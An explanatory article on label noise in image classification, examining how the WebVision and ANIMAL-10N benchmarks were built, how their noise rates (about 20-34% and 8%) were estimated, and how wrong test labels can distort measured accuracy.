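# Evaluating image classifiers on real noisy labels: what WebVision and ANIMAL-10N test and what they cannot show

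## What is label noise, and why test on datasets where it occurs naturally?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "wolf", "coyote" or "lynx". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values (parameters). They learn from thousands or millions of pictures, each with a label that names its class. People or automatic procedures supply those labels, and both make mistakes. Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported rates from 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets.

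If somebody labels a photograph of a wolf "coyote", the harm depends on whether the photograph is in the training set or the test set. The network learns from the training set, and researchers hold back the test set to measure how well it classifies pictures it has not seen before. A wrong label in the test set makes that measurement less accurate, because a network that correctly answers "wolf" loses a point. If the mislabelled photograph is in the training set, it pushes the network towards a wrong answer.

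### How a network memorises a wrong label

Training consists of many small corrections. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every class, and the training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the picture's label. If the network gives "coyote" a probability of 0.05 for the mislabelled wolf, the loss is about 3.0, whereas at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Because it has no access to the true class, it trains the network to label this wolf "coyote", just as it does with real coyotes.

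Early in training, the mislabelled wolf has little effect on the network, because the correctly labelled wolves outnumber it and have visible features in common. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. Once the ordinary wolves have losses near zero, they barely change the network, and most of the remaining loss comes from the pictures that don't fit the shared patterns. A large network has enough parameters to fit each of those pictures using details unique to it, perhaps a fence post or a patch of snow. This is called memorisation, because the network reproduces the label of a particular training picture without learning anything that applies to other pictures.

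Neural networks can memorise even completely random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly labelled the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored only about 10% on the test set, which is what guessing gives. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n pictures made of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 103,000 parameters, and the largest network in their CIFAR-10 comparison had over 1.7 million. In the experiment closest to the case of the wolf, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and the error on test pictures rose steadily with the share of corrupted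 labels.

The effect of a memorised wrong label on a network's predictions for new pictures seems to depend a good deal on the network's random starting point. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from a different starting point. The networks ended in near-perfect agreement on the training pictures. On unseen pictures, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on, and their accuracy stayed near chance. If a memorised label simply spread to the most similar pictures, by some measure common to all the networks, they should have agreed on the unseen pictures too. The usual explanation, that the network bends the boundary between "wolf" and "coyote" around a mislabelled photograph and new wolves then fall on the wrong side, is therefore probably too simple. However, every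 training label in that experiment was random, while a dataset with one wrong label in five still has most of its structure, so the result applies only loosely to ordinary label noise.

### Describing the errors

Researchers summarise a pattern of errors in a transition matrix. This is a table T whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of true class i carries label j:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{label } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

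Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probability of a correct label. If all classes are the same size, the noise rate is 1 minus the average of the diagonal.

Much of the field works with synthetic noise, errors that researchers make on purpose by flipping correct labels according to a rule. In symmetric noise a label flips to every other class with equal chance. With c classes and a noise rate ε, the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and all the others are ε/(c − 1). For three classes at 20% noise:

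| True class | labelled "wolf" | labelled "coyote" | labelled "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| coyote | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| lynx | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In pair noise each class flips to one fixed other class, so all the errors in a row fall in a single cell:

| True class | labelled "wolf" | labelled "coyote" | labelled "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| coyote | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
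| lynx | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) presents pair noise as a simulation of annotators who confuse only very similar classes. The wolf row fits that description, but the coyote row does not, because a common recipe flips labels from each class to the next one on the list, whether or not the two are similar. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, call this recipe "asymmetric-next" and use "pair" for a version in which two classes swap labels with each other. That version needs an even number of classes for every class to have a partner.

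When adding symmetric noise, some researchers draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one, so a "flipped" label is sometimes still correct. A nominal 20% in the three-class example then yields only 13.3% wrong labels, and a nominal 80% with ten classes yields 72%. Papers sometimes confuse this convention with the one that excludes the true label. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) describes the version that includes the true label, but its formula is for the version that excludes it. The share of wrong labels may therefore differ between two papers that both report "80% symmetric noise".

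In both tables, the correct label is the most frequent one in every row. If errors depend only on the class, a photograph that is plainly a wolf is labelled "wolf" with probability 0.8, and a network that learned those probabilities exactly, without memorising individual labels, would still rank "wolf" first. This holds only while the noise rate is low enough. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) gives the limits as below 50% for pair noise and below (c − 1)/c for symmetric noise, where c is the number of classes. With three classes, the symmetric limit is two-thirds. At that rate every entry in the symmetric table equals one-third, so the labels hold no information about the classes.

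Real labeling mistakes rarely depend on the class alone. An annotator is more likely to mislabel a wolf photographed at dusk than one in full sun. Label noise is instance-dependent when the probability of a mistake depends on the individual image $x$ as well as its class, so each image effectively has its own matrix, $T_{ij}(x)$. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical diagnosis as the typical setting, because label accuracy there depends on the quality or difficulty of the case.

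The class-level matrix averages over such differences and can hide them. For example, a set of 1,000 wolf photographs might contain 900 clear ones and 100 taken at dusk. If annotators label 135 of the clear wolves (15%) and 65 of the dusk wolves (65%) as coyotes, the 200 errors give the same wolf row as in the pair table, 0.8 and 0.2. But the most frequent label for the dusk photographs is wrong, so a network that learned the label probabilities perfectly and memorised nothing would still classify wolves at dusk as coyotes.

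The matrix has no row for open-set noise, which consists of images that belong to none of the dataset's classes but carry one of their labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, illustrate it with a dataset of two classes, jasmine and cat. A zoo map labelled "cat" is an open-set error because neither label is correct, whereas a cat labelled "jasmine" is a closed-set error because its true class is in the dataset. Wang and colleagues expect open-set noise wherever people collect images with a search engine and use the query as the label. Researchers can also create it artificially. De Santana and Cordeiro replaced part of the CIFAR-10 training set with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels.

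### The standard experiment

Nearly every study of the subject uses the same design. The researchers train a network on the noisy labels, with whatever method they are proposing to limit the damage, and then test it on images with clean labels. A clean label is one that they take to be correct, usually because people have checked it. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scored class matches the test label:

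$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{\text{test images where the top class equals the test label}}{\text{all test images}}$$

Song and colleagues describe the usual measure of a classifier trained on noisy labels as its accuracy on "unbiased and clean" examples from outside the training set, though both properties are assumed. Accuracy on the training labels would be useless, because a network that had memorised every mistake would score 100%.

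Calling a test set "clean" relies on the assumption that its labels are right. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a network that classifies every picture correctly scores 95%. A network that has learned from its training labels to call pale wolves coyotes scores too high if the test annotators made the same mistake. When two methods score one percentage point apart, such errors could account for the whole difference.

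Calling test accuracy unbiased assumes that the test images resemble the ones of interest. A wildlife biologist who uses automatic cameras in a forest needs a classifier that can recognize animals photographed at night, half hidden and often young. High accuracy on well-lit portraits of adult wolves would be poor evidence that a classifier can do this, even if every test label were correct.

### Artificial errors and natural ones

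Synthetic noise suits this design well. The researcher starts from labels that are almost all correct and keeps a copy, so the correct label is known for almost every training image. The researcher can then count how many wrong labels a network has memorised. If a method selects images it treats as correctly labelled, the researcher can also compute the share of selected images whose labels are correct (label precision) and the share of all correctly labelled images that the method selected (label recall). Researchers can also choose the noise rate. For example, de Santana and Cordeiro ran CIFAR-10 at 20%, 50% and 80% symmetric noise with the same images and the same network. Wei and colleagues also point out that the clean structure of synthetic noise has greatly helped statistical analysis.

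The weakness of synthetic noise is that the researcher chooses the rule that generates the errors. If a method assumes that errors follow a transition matrix, testing it on errors drawn from a transition matrix guarantees that its assumption holds. Instance-dependent recipes produce more realistic noise, but it still differs from real noise. One such recipe trains a network on clean data and uses its prediction errors to decide which labels to flip. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, object that this imitates the mistakes of networks rather than people.

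Researchers therefore want datasets in which the labeling errors occurred naturally. In most of these datasets, nobody has checked most of the training labels, so researchers can only estimate the noise rate, and they cannot vary it to see when a method fails. Many papers report tests on both added and natural noise. For example, the code page for *SELFIE*, a method from kaist-dmlab, lists three clean datasets to which the developers added pair and symmetric noise, and one in which they kept the annotators' original errors.

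*SELFIE* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2019) tested its training method on ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of 55,000 photographs of ten animals. The animals form five easily confused pairs, such as wolf and coyote. People labelled the photographs by eye, and the wrong labels are their honest mistakes.

WebVision is far larger and noisy for a different reason. In *WebVision Database*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) collected 2.4 million training images from Google Image Search and Flickr and labeled each one with the class of the query that returned it. The queries cover the 1,000 classes of ILSVRC12, the 2012 edition of the ImageNet recognition challenge. The validation and test sets each contain 50,000 human-checked images.

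Both datasets yield a single accuracy figure, which can hide much about which images a classifier gets wrong. A subpopulation is a group of images, within one class or across several, that share a feature. The wolves at dusk are one example, and young animals of every species are another. Subpopulations can differ in how often their labels are wrong and in how hard they are to classify. Wei and colleagues list synthetic noise models that give each subpopulation its own noise rate.

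A hard example is a correctly labelled image that a classifier learns late or gets wrong. Arpit and colleagues looked for such images by training a small network 100 times from different random starts, each time for one pass through the data. With real data, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run or incorrectly in nearly every run, whereas with random inputs the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the image, not only on chance variation between runs.

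Hard examples in ANIMAL-10N can look odd. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, a 2024 survey and benchmark, used an automatic detector of wrong labels to rank 10,000 of the dataset's images by trust score. Among the lowest-ranked in their classes were a coyote sitting in a bus and drawings of a cheetah and a wolf. A drawing of a wolf labelled "wolf" is unusual but correct, and a classifier trained on photographs may give it as high a loss as a photograph of a wolf labelled "coyote".

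## How was WebVision built, and how noisy is it?

WebVision's training labels come from search queries, so their errors depend on how the organisers worded the queries and on what two websites returned. Li and colleagues reused the 1,000 classes of ILSVRC12 so that they could directly compare a network trained on raw web images with one trained on ImageNet's human-checked images. Each class is a synset, a group of synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, such as "lighter, light, igniter, ignitor".

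### From 1,000 classes to 2.4 million images

The organisers searched for each synonym separately on Google Image Search and the photo-sharing site Flickr. This works only if a word belongs to a single class. "Crane" names both a bird and a machine, which are separate classes in ILSVRC12, so searching for the word alone would have given both classes the same mixture of pictures. The organisers instead searched for "crane bird" for the bird class, and "crane truck" and "crane tower" for the machine class. They dropped some words altogether, such as "loggerhead", which can mean a turtle or a bird, and kept only the unambiguous names for the turtle (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017, *WebVision Challenge*). The final list had 1,631 queries.

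The WebVision team downloaded up to 2,000 images per query from Flickr and discarded those less than 500 pixels on the shorter side, which left 1.6 million. They took as many as they could get from Google, usually 600 to 1,000 per query, and had 1.1 million after removing dead links. The query alone determined the label, so any image returned for "crane bird" went into the bird class whether or not it showed a crane. Repairing the query list removed conflicts between classes but not irrelevant search results.

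Google's images usually show the object clearly against a plain background, while Flickr's show it in varied surroundings and sometimes quite small. The number of training images per class ranges from about 300 to more than 10,000, whereas no class in ILSVRC12 has more than 1,300. Classes with many synonyms tend to be large because each synonym brought in its own search results. Class sizes also differ because some subjects are more common on the two sites.

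### The human check and what it selects

For the validation and test sets, the organisers drew 200 images at random from each class and sent all 200,000 to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged whether each image's query label was correct, and the image passed if at least two said it was. (The paper's wording is "more than two", which would mean all three, but two votes are enough in its counts.) If fewer than 100 images in a class passed, the organisers sent out more. They ended up with 100 accepted images per class, 50 for the validation set and 50 for the test set.

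They then looked for training images that were nearly identical to validation or test images. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, compressed it to 500 numbers and measured the distances between pictures. They removed the 5,000 training images closest to a validation or test image. Because they removed a fixed number rather than every image below some distance, a few near-copies may remain. The final training set has 2,439,574 images, 1,459,125 from Flickr and 980,449 from Google.

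The check makes the validation and test labels far more reliable than the training labels, but it also changes which images those sets contain. Workers reject images with wrong labels, and they may also reject images whose labels are right but hard to confirm. Suppose 160 of a class's 200 images have correct labels, and 40 of those 160 are difficult, perhaps because the bird is young or far away. If workers accept all 120 clear images but only 20 of the difficult ones, difficult images make up about 14% of the accepted images, compared with 25% of all the correctly labelled ones. A network's accuracy on the accepted images will then overstate its accuracy on all the correctly labelled images that the same searches return.

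The size of this effect probably differs a lot between classes. For "tractor", 199 of the first 200 images passed, so the tractors in the test set are close to a random sample of what the searches found. For "lighter", only 24 passed. At that rate the organisers would have had to check more than 800 images to find 100, and the lighters in the test set represent about an eighth of the search results. Most of the rejected pictures presumably showed something else, since "light" is one of the synonyms, but we can't tell from the vote data which ones were real lighters that the workers failed to recognise.

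The workers also had an easier task than the classifier, because they judged one proposed label instead of choosing among 1,000. Someone who sees a small orange and black bird labeled "brambling" may well accept the label without knowing which other finches look similar. The workers could therefore have approved some images labeled with a similar but wrong species, and the check would be weakest in classes where the only difficulty is telling species apart.

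### Why papers say 20% when the votes also allow 34%

WebVision's noise estimates also come from the first round of votes. About 66% of the 200,000 images received two or three votes, and about 20% received none. The remaining 14% or so received one vote, meaning that one worker accepted the label and two rejected it.

The noise rate depends on whether that 14% counts as wrong. Li and colleagues describe only the images without any votes as truly noisy, which gives 20%, and most later papers repeat that figure. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) does so, as do Pan, Wei and colleagues in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) and Li and Zhu. If the images with one vote also count as wrong, the rate is 34%. *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* (2024) gives a range of 20% to 34%.

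The usual 20% estimate does not count images with one vote as noise, but the organisers excluded such images from the test set. About a third of the images failed this stricter standard. Neither figure is a strict bound, because three workers can all reject a correct label if the species is unfamiliar, and two can confirm a wrong one.

Both figures are also averages over classes rather than over training images, because the organisers checked the same number of images from every class. Some classes in the training set are more than thirty times as large as others. The share of wrong labels among the 2.4 million images is therefore higher than the votes suggest if the large classes are noisier than the small ones, and lower if they are cleaner. The weighting could matter with classes as different as "tractor" and "lighter", but Li and colleagues do not report a weighted figure.

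### Can a larger number of images make up for wrong labels?

Li and colleagues used WebVision to test whether many images with noisy labels could replace fewer images with clean ones. They trained AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that served as a standard baseline, on WebVision with the query labels unchanged. They trained another AlexNet on ILSVRC12 and tested both on the WebVision validation set. The network trained on WebVision had a top-1 accuracy of 57.03%, against 52.58% for the one trained on ILSVRC12, but it had learned from almost twice as many images.

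To remove that advantage, they repeated the comparison with training sets of equal size (128,000, 320,000, 640,000 and 1.28 million images). They also matched the number of images per class, duplicating WebVision images where a class had too few. At 1.28 million images, WebVision still led by 55.11% to 52.58%. Its lead shrank with smaller training sets, and at 128,000 images the network trained on WebVision did worse. Li and colleagues concluded that a large number of training images neutralises the harm from label noise.

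This reading is doubtful because the validation images come from the same searches as the WebVision training images. The network trained on WebVision was therefore trained on many pictures of the same kind, while the one trained on ILSVRC12 was not. Its lead of about 2.5 points is the benefit of matching test images minus the harm from wrong labels. Matching might add six points while the noise lowers accuracy by about 3.5, or it might add only 2.5 while the noise does no harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WebVision may benefit in this way, and the network trained on ILSVRC12 does lead when they test on ILSVRC12's own validation images, but they keep their conclusion.

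The results for small training sets are more informative, because the network trained on web images does worse there even though the test set favours it. In a separate comparison, the network trained on 10% of WebVision (roughly 244,000 images) reached 30.47%, and the one trained on 25% of ILSVRC12 (roughly 320,000 images) reached 39.65%. Going by how fast the ILSVRC12 network improved with more data, the difference in size might explain about three of the nine points. The rest is a real disadvantage of the web images. Wrong labels are the obvious cause, though the web images may have other weaknesses too.

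The change in the gap with size also gives some support to the claim that more data helps against noise. If matching test images added the same number of points at every size, the noise would have to do less harm at 1.28 million images than at 128,000. But the benefit of the match may grow with the number of training images, and the experiment did not measure that.

Li and colleagues also tested the two networks on two older image collections, Caltech-256 and PASCAL VOC 2007, so that neither network had the advantage of test images from its own dataset. They used each network's internal features to train simple classifiers for these collections. The features from WebVision and ILSVRC12 performed almost equally well on Caltech-256 (70.43% and 70.44% accuracy), and WebVision's were better on PASCAL VOC (77.78 against 75.65 mean average precision). The WebVision network had again been trained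 on the full 2.4 million images, however. This is decent evidence that a large noisy dataset can be as useful as a clean dataset half its size, but it doesn't show that the noise is harmless. Testing that would require training on the same WebVision images twice, once with the query labels and once with corrected labels.

### The challenge and the larger version

The organisers, most of them at ETH Zurich, also ran a public competition in 2017. Entrants could train only on the web images and had to predict the test set's secret labels. They submitted five guesses per image, and an image counted as correct if any guess matched its label. According to ETH Zurich's published results, the company Malong won with 94.78%. A year later the organisers held a second challenge on WebVision 2.0, which has 5,000 classes and 16 million training images. ETH Zurich's *WebVision Dataset 2.0* explains that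 they added the 4,000 ImageNet classes with the most images, leaving out any class that was a broader or narrower version of another. They also generated the queries automatically instead of writing them by hand, and ETH Zurich's *WebVision2018 Database* (2018) lists 12,597 of them.

### Mini-WebVision

Most research on noisy labels instead used a much smaller test. *MentorNet* (2017) presented a training method in which one network learns how much weight another should give to each training image. Its experiments on WebVision ran on 50 graphics processors. The paper compared methods "for quick experiments" on a subset it called Mini, which contains the Google images for the first 50 classes. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same subset for the same reason. *MentorNet* reported its Mini results only on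 the ILSVRC12 validation set, but Chen and colleagues reported theirs on both the WebVision and ILSVRC12 validation sets, as most later papers do.

The 50 classes are the first in ILSVRC12's numbering, which groups related classes together. All are fish, birds, amphibians or reptiles, so a test on mini-WebVision depends heavily on telling similar species apart. *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (2022) counts 65,944 training images and 2,500 validation images (50 per class). *CMW-Net* (2022) gives about 61,000 training images for what it describes as the same subset. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) kept the Flickr images as well and had 137,000, so its scores on the same 50 classes belong to a different benchmark.

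Neither *MentorNet* nor Chen and colleagues gave a noise rate for the subset. Chen and colleagues did have a way to estimate one. They split a noisy dataset in half, train a network on one half and count how often its predictions agree with the labels of the other. Suppose the noise is symmetric with rate ε over c classes, and the network reproduces the pattern of errors that it was trained on. Its prediction and the label then agree if both are correct, or if both are wrong in the same way:

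$$P(\text{agreement}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{c-1}$$

With 50 classes and 20% noise, the formula gives an agreement of about 64%, and one can solve for ε given a measured agreement. On real data the method would probably overestimate the noise rate, because a network also makes ordinary mistakes and the formula attributes all disagreement to noise. Chen and colleagues published no such estimate for WebVision. They showed six pictures that their method had picked out as mislabelled, including one labelled as a brambling and one as a box turtle. These pictures confirm that the subset contains wrong labels, but they don't show how many.

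Later papers usually quote the 20% figure for all of WebVision and then train on mini-WebVision, as Pan and colleagues do. The votes behind that figure cover 1,000 classes and both websites, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for 50 animal classes from Google alone.

The best evidence on label noise in mini-WebVision comes from a manual check by Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021) in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*. They drew three random samples of 2,000 images from the subset and marked every image whose label was wrong. They then sorted the mislabeled images into those that belonged to another of the 50 classes and those that belonged to none of them, which are open-set noise.

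| Judgement | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 1,441 | 1,440 | 1,335 | 70.3% |
| Open-set noise | 460 | 429 | 573 | 24.4% |
| Belongs to another of the 50 classes | 98 | 130 | 91 | 5.3% |

The noise rate is thus about 30%, compared with the 20% that papers usually quote for the whole dataset. The Google images are supposed to be cleaner than the rest, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless these 50 classes are noisier than average. A University of Central Florida team in the 2017 challenge described the Google images as cleaner than the Flickr images and got better results by training on them alone than on the mixture.

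The 30% estimate is uncertain because the third sample has about five percentage points fewer correct labels than the other two. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between random samples of 2,000, so the standard for a correct label may have shifted between samples. Even the two cleaner samples have 28% wrong labels.

About four in five of the errors are open-set, but this partly reflects the cut to 50 classes. If a search for a lizard returns a photograph of a cat, the photograph is open-set noise in mini-WebVision, because the subset has no cats. In the full dataset it would be an ordinary error, because its ILSVRC12 classes include several breeds of cat. So the share of open-set noise could be lower in the full dataset, but the hand check doesn't measure it.

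Mini-WebVision also has unequal classes. According to *Prototype-Anchored Learning for Learning with Imperfect Annotations* (2022), the largest has 3,134 training images and the smallest 462, a ratio of almost seven to one. Every class has 50 validation images, so the smallest training class counts as much as the largest in the scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, use the subset to test methods on noise and imbalance together, and describe its noise rate as unknown. They argue that the two problems are connected in many real datasets because annotators tend to mistake rare classes for common ones. This may not apply to WebVision, where no annotator chose the training labels and a class is large mainly because its name has many synonyms or its subject is popular online. Either way, a method can gain accuracy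 on mini-WebVision by handling small classes better, without coping any better with wrong labels.

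## How was ANIMAL-10N built, and where does its 8% noise rate come from?

People labeled ANIMAL-10N's images by eye, whereas WebVision's training labels came from search queries. A research group at KAIST, a South Korean university, built ANIMAL-10N around five pairs of similar animals: cat and lynx, jaguar and cheetah, wolf and coyote, chimpanzee and orangutan, and hamster and guinea pig.

Some of these pairs are harder to tell apart than others. Orangutans have reddish hair and chimpanzees mostly black, so they are easy to distinguish in a clear photograph. Wolves and coyotes differ mainly in size and build, which are hard to judge in a photograph without anything to show scale. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) call ANIMAL-10N's pairs only "mildly confusable" in *dopanim*, which presents a later dataset of animals that look even more alike.

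### From search results to labels

According to Li and Zhu, the developers searched Bing and Google for each animal's name and downloaded 6,000 images per animal, 60,000 in all. They recruited ten undergraduates and five graduate students through KAIST's online community and trained them for an hour. Each student labelled 4,000 images. Removing irrelevant images left about 55,000, which the developers split into 50,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each animal has roughly 5,000 training images and 500 test images.

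The developers used search words to find and download the images, and the students assigned the labels. On their code page, kaist-dmlab, the developers attribute the noise to "human mistakes". Some later descriptions attribute it to the search keywords instead, which would make ANIMAL-10N a small version of WebVision. These two causes produce different errors. A search for "coyote" can return a map or a sports logo, whereas a student who mislabels a coyote will usually call it a wolf.

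The developers removed about 5,000 images, one in twelve, as irrelevant. This probably eliminated most of the open-set noise, a type of noise that affected about a quarter of the images in the hand check of mini-WebVision. Li and Zhu do not explain what counted as irrelevant. If the developers also removed photographs in which the animal was hard to see, the remaining images are easier to classify than the search results as a whole.

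Fifteen students each labelled 4,000 images, giving 60,000 labels in total, or one per image. The WebVision organisers had three votes on every image they checked and could see where the workers disagreed, which isn't possible with ANIMAL-10N. Herde and colleagues also note that the public data do not show which student labelled which image. Researchers who download the dataset therefore can't tell whether the mistakes are spread evenly over the students or come mostly from a few of them.

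One confused student could have noticeably affected the labels. If every student received 400 images of each animal and one of them swapped wolves and coyotes throughout, that student would have produced 800 wrong labels. That is 1.3% of the 60,000 images, and a sixth of all the errors if the noise rate is 8%. These errors would also be far more regular than occasional slips by 15 people.

The group distributes the images at 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, a jaguar's rosettes can blur to look like a cheetah's spots, and the tufts on a lynx's ears may disappear. If the students labeled the photographs at their original size, they saw details that are missing from the small versions used to train a network. In that case, some test images may be impossible to classify reliably even though their labels are correct.

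### How a training setting became the noise rate

The 8% figure comes from tuning SELFIE, the training method published with the dataset. SELFIE takes an estimate of the noise rate as input and uses it to decide how many images in each training batch to treat as correctly labelled, choosing those with the lowest losses. With batches of 128 images and a rate of 8%, that is about 118 images. SELFIE also replaces an image's label if the network has consistently predicted the same class for it in recent passes through the data. It leaves the remaining images out of that training step.

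SELFIE needs a noise rate as input. The researchers knew the rate for synthetic noise, but for ANIMAL-10N they had to find a value, and kaist-dmlab reports that they used cross-validation with grid search. Grid search means trying each value in a list and keeping the best. Cross-validation means dividing the training set into parts and measuring accuracy on each part after training on the others. SELFIE was most accurate with the noise rate set to 8%, so the group adopted 8% as the dataset's noise rate.

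The best setting should be near the true noise rate. If it is much too low, SELFIE trains on many wrong labels as though they were correct, and if it is much too high, SELFIE withholds many correctly labelled images. But the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. SELFIE first withholds the correctly labelled images with high losses, which are often the unusual ones most useful for training. The best setting will be below the true noise rate if losing these images hurts more than training on a similar number of wrong labels, and above it if losing them hurts less.

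A second problem is that the images left out for scoring also have noisy labels. Suppose the students regularly mistook coyotes with thick winter fur for wolves. A network that had learned the same mistake would agree with more of the left-out labels than one that recognised the coyotes. Cross-validation would therefore favour settings that let the network learn the mistake, and the search would tend not to count these labels as noise. The search is better at detecting errors that can't be predicted from the photograph, such as a student pressing the wrong key. This is a reason to suspect that 8% is too low, by an amount that depends on how regular the students' mistakes were.

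The 8% estimate is also less precise than it looks. A grid search can only return one of the rates it tried, and accuracy often changes little around the best one. Retraining the same network from a different random start can change its accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, which may be enough to make 6% or 10% look best. The group's code page gives no margin of error.

Even if the overall rate is correct, the rates for individual animals could be very different. If four of the five pairs had 4% wrong labels and the fifth had 24%, the average would still be 8%. Training a classifier to distinguish the fifth pair would then be much harder than the overall rate suggests.

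Later papers repeat the estimate without adding evidence for it. Li and Zhu give the noise rate as about 8%, the lowest of the four real datasets they review. The others are WebVision, Food-101N (18.4%) and Clothing1M (38.5%). Herde and colleagues list the students' accuracy as approximately 92%, which appears to be 100% minus the same estimate.

Having experts check a random sample of the labels would give better evidence. If they checked 2,000 images and found 8% of the labels wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.8% to 9.2%. They could also report an error rate for each pair of animals, although 200 images per animal would give only rough figures. Neither the code page nor Li and Zhu's survey includes such a check.

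An expert check of another dataset suggests that 8% is at least plausible. In *Bugs in the Data*, ecologists working with Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12% of ImageNet's validation images of wild animals were mislabelled. But ImageNet distinguishes far more species, so its error rate doesn't directly apply to students choosing among ten animals.

### Are the test labels clean?

ANIMAL-10N's 5,000 test images probably include some with wrong labels, although some papers describe them as clean, as the standard experiment requires. In Li and Zhu's account, the students labelled the images first, and the developers then divided the 55,000 that remained into training and test sets. Unless somebody corrected the test labels after that, they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. If the division was random, they also contain them at about the same rate, so an 8% noise rate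 would mean about 400 wrong labels in the test set.

The group's documentation fits this reading. In its list of benchmark datasets, kaist-dmlab marks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as clean and ANIMAL-10N as noisy, and it does not mention any correction of the test labels. It refers once to the noise rate "of training data", which could suggest that the test data are different. But cross-validation normally uses only the training set, so the phrase may just describe which data the estimate came from.

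The discussion of ANIMAL-10N in *dopanim* is weaker evidence. Herde and colleagues mainly compare datasets that have both true labels and noisy labels from several people, and they call ANIMAL-10N an exception. That could mean it lacks true labels, doesn't record who labelled what, or both.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents wrong test labels in ten datasets and notes that most earlier work on noisy labels had concentrated on training sets. Such errors would be a bigger problem in ANIMAL-10N, because researchers use it specifically to find out whether a method can overcome wrong labels.

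### How wrong test labels change the score

The effect is easy to calculate if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the students'. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of wrong test labels. A classifier gains a point when its answer and the label are both correct. It also gains one when both are wrong in the same way. If q is the chance that a wrong answer on a mislabelled image matches its wrong label, then

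$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,q$$

In ANIMAL-10N, q, the chance that a wrong prediction matches a wrong label, is probably close to 1. A student who mislabels a wolf will usually choose "coyote", and a network that misclassifies it will usually make the same mistake. With a true accuracy of 95%, 8% wrong test labels and q = 1, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, or 87.8%. A perfect classifier would score 92%. Matches between wrong predictions and wrong labels add only 0.4 points to the measured accuracy, so the value of q makes little difference.

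The errors also shrink the measured differences between methods. With the same e and q, a one-point difference in true accuracy becomes a 0.84-point difference in measured accuracy. The order of the methods stays the same apart from chance, so a researcher could still find out which of two methods is better.

However, this depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and they probably aren't. A wolf half hidden behind a tree is hard for both a student and a network to identify, and in a pair of similar species there is usually only one tempting wrong answer. The same 15 students also labelled both the training and test images, so a network can score higher by learning to repeat their consistent mistakes.

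The following example compares three classifiers on 5,000 test images, 400 of which have wrong labels. Labellers and classifiers make mistakes only between the two animals in a pair, so any wrong answer on a mislabelled image matches its label.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Wrong answers on correctly labelled images | Wrong answers on mislabelled images | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
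| Perfect | 95% + 5% = 100% | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Mistakes unrelated to the students' | 95% | 230 | 20 | 87.8% |
| Has learned many of the students' mistakes | 93% | 100 | 250 | 95.0% |

The third classifier's true accuracy is two points lower than the second's, but its measured accuracy is more than seven points higher. It also exceeds the perfect classifier's measured accuracy of 92%, so 92% is not an upper limit. A classifier that reproduced all 400 wrong labels and made no other mistakes would have a true accuracy of 92% and a measured accuracy of 100%.

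The example is deliberately extreme. A network can't learn a general rule from isolated mistakes, and it will tend to learn a wrong answer only for a recognisable kind of image that the students mislabelled more often than not. Such groups can't be very large, because only about 8% of all labels are wrong. If 60% of a group's labels were wrong, it could contain at most about 13% of the dataset, even if it accounted for every error.

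Much smaller effects could still reverse a close comparison. Suppose two methods give the same answers except on 25 mislabelled test images, where the first identifies the animal correctly and the second repeats the students' mistake. The second method would score half a percentage point higher, although the first is more accurate by the same amount. A method that overcame the students' regular mistakes would therefore lose points on test images mislabelled in the same way.

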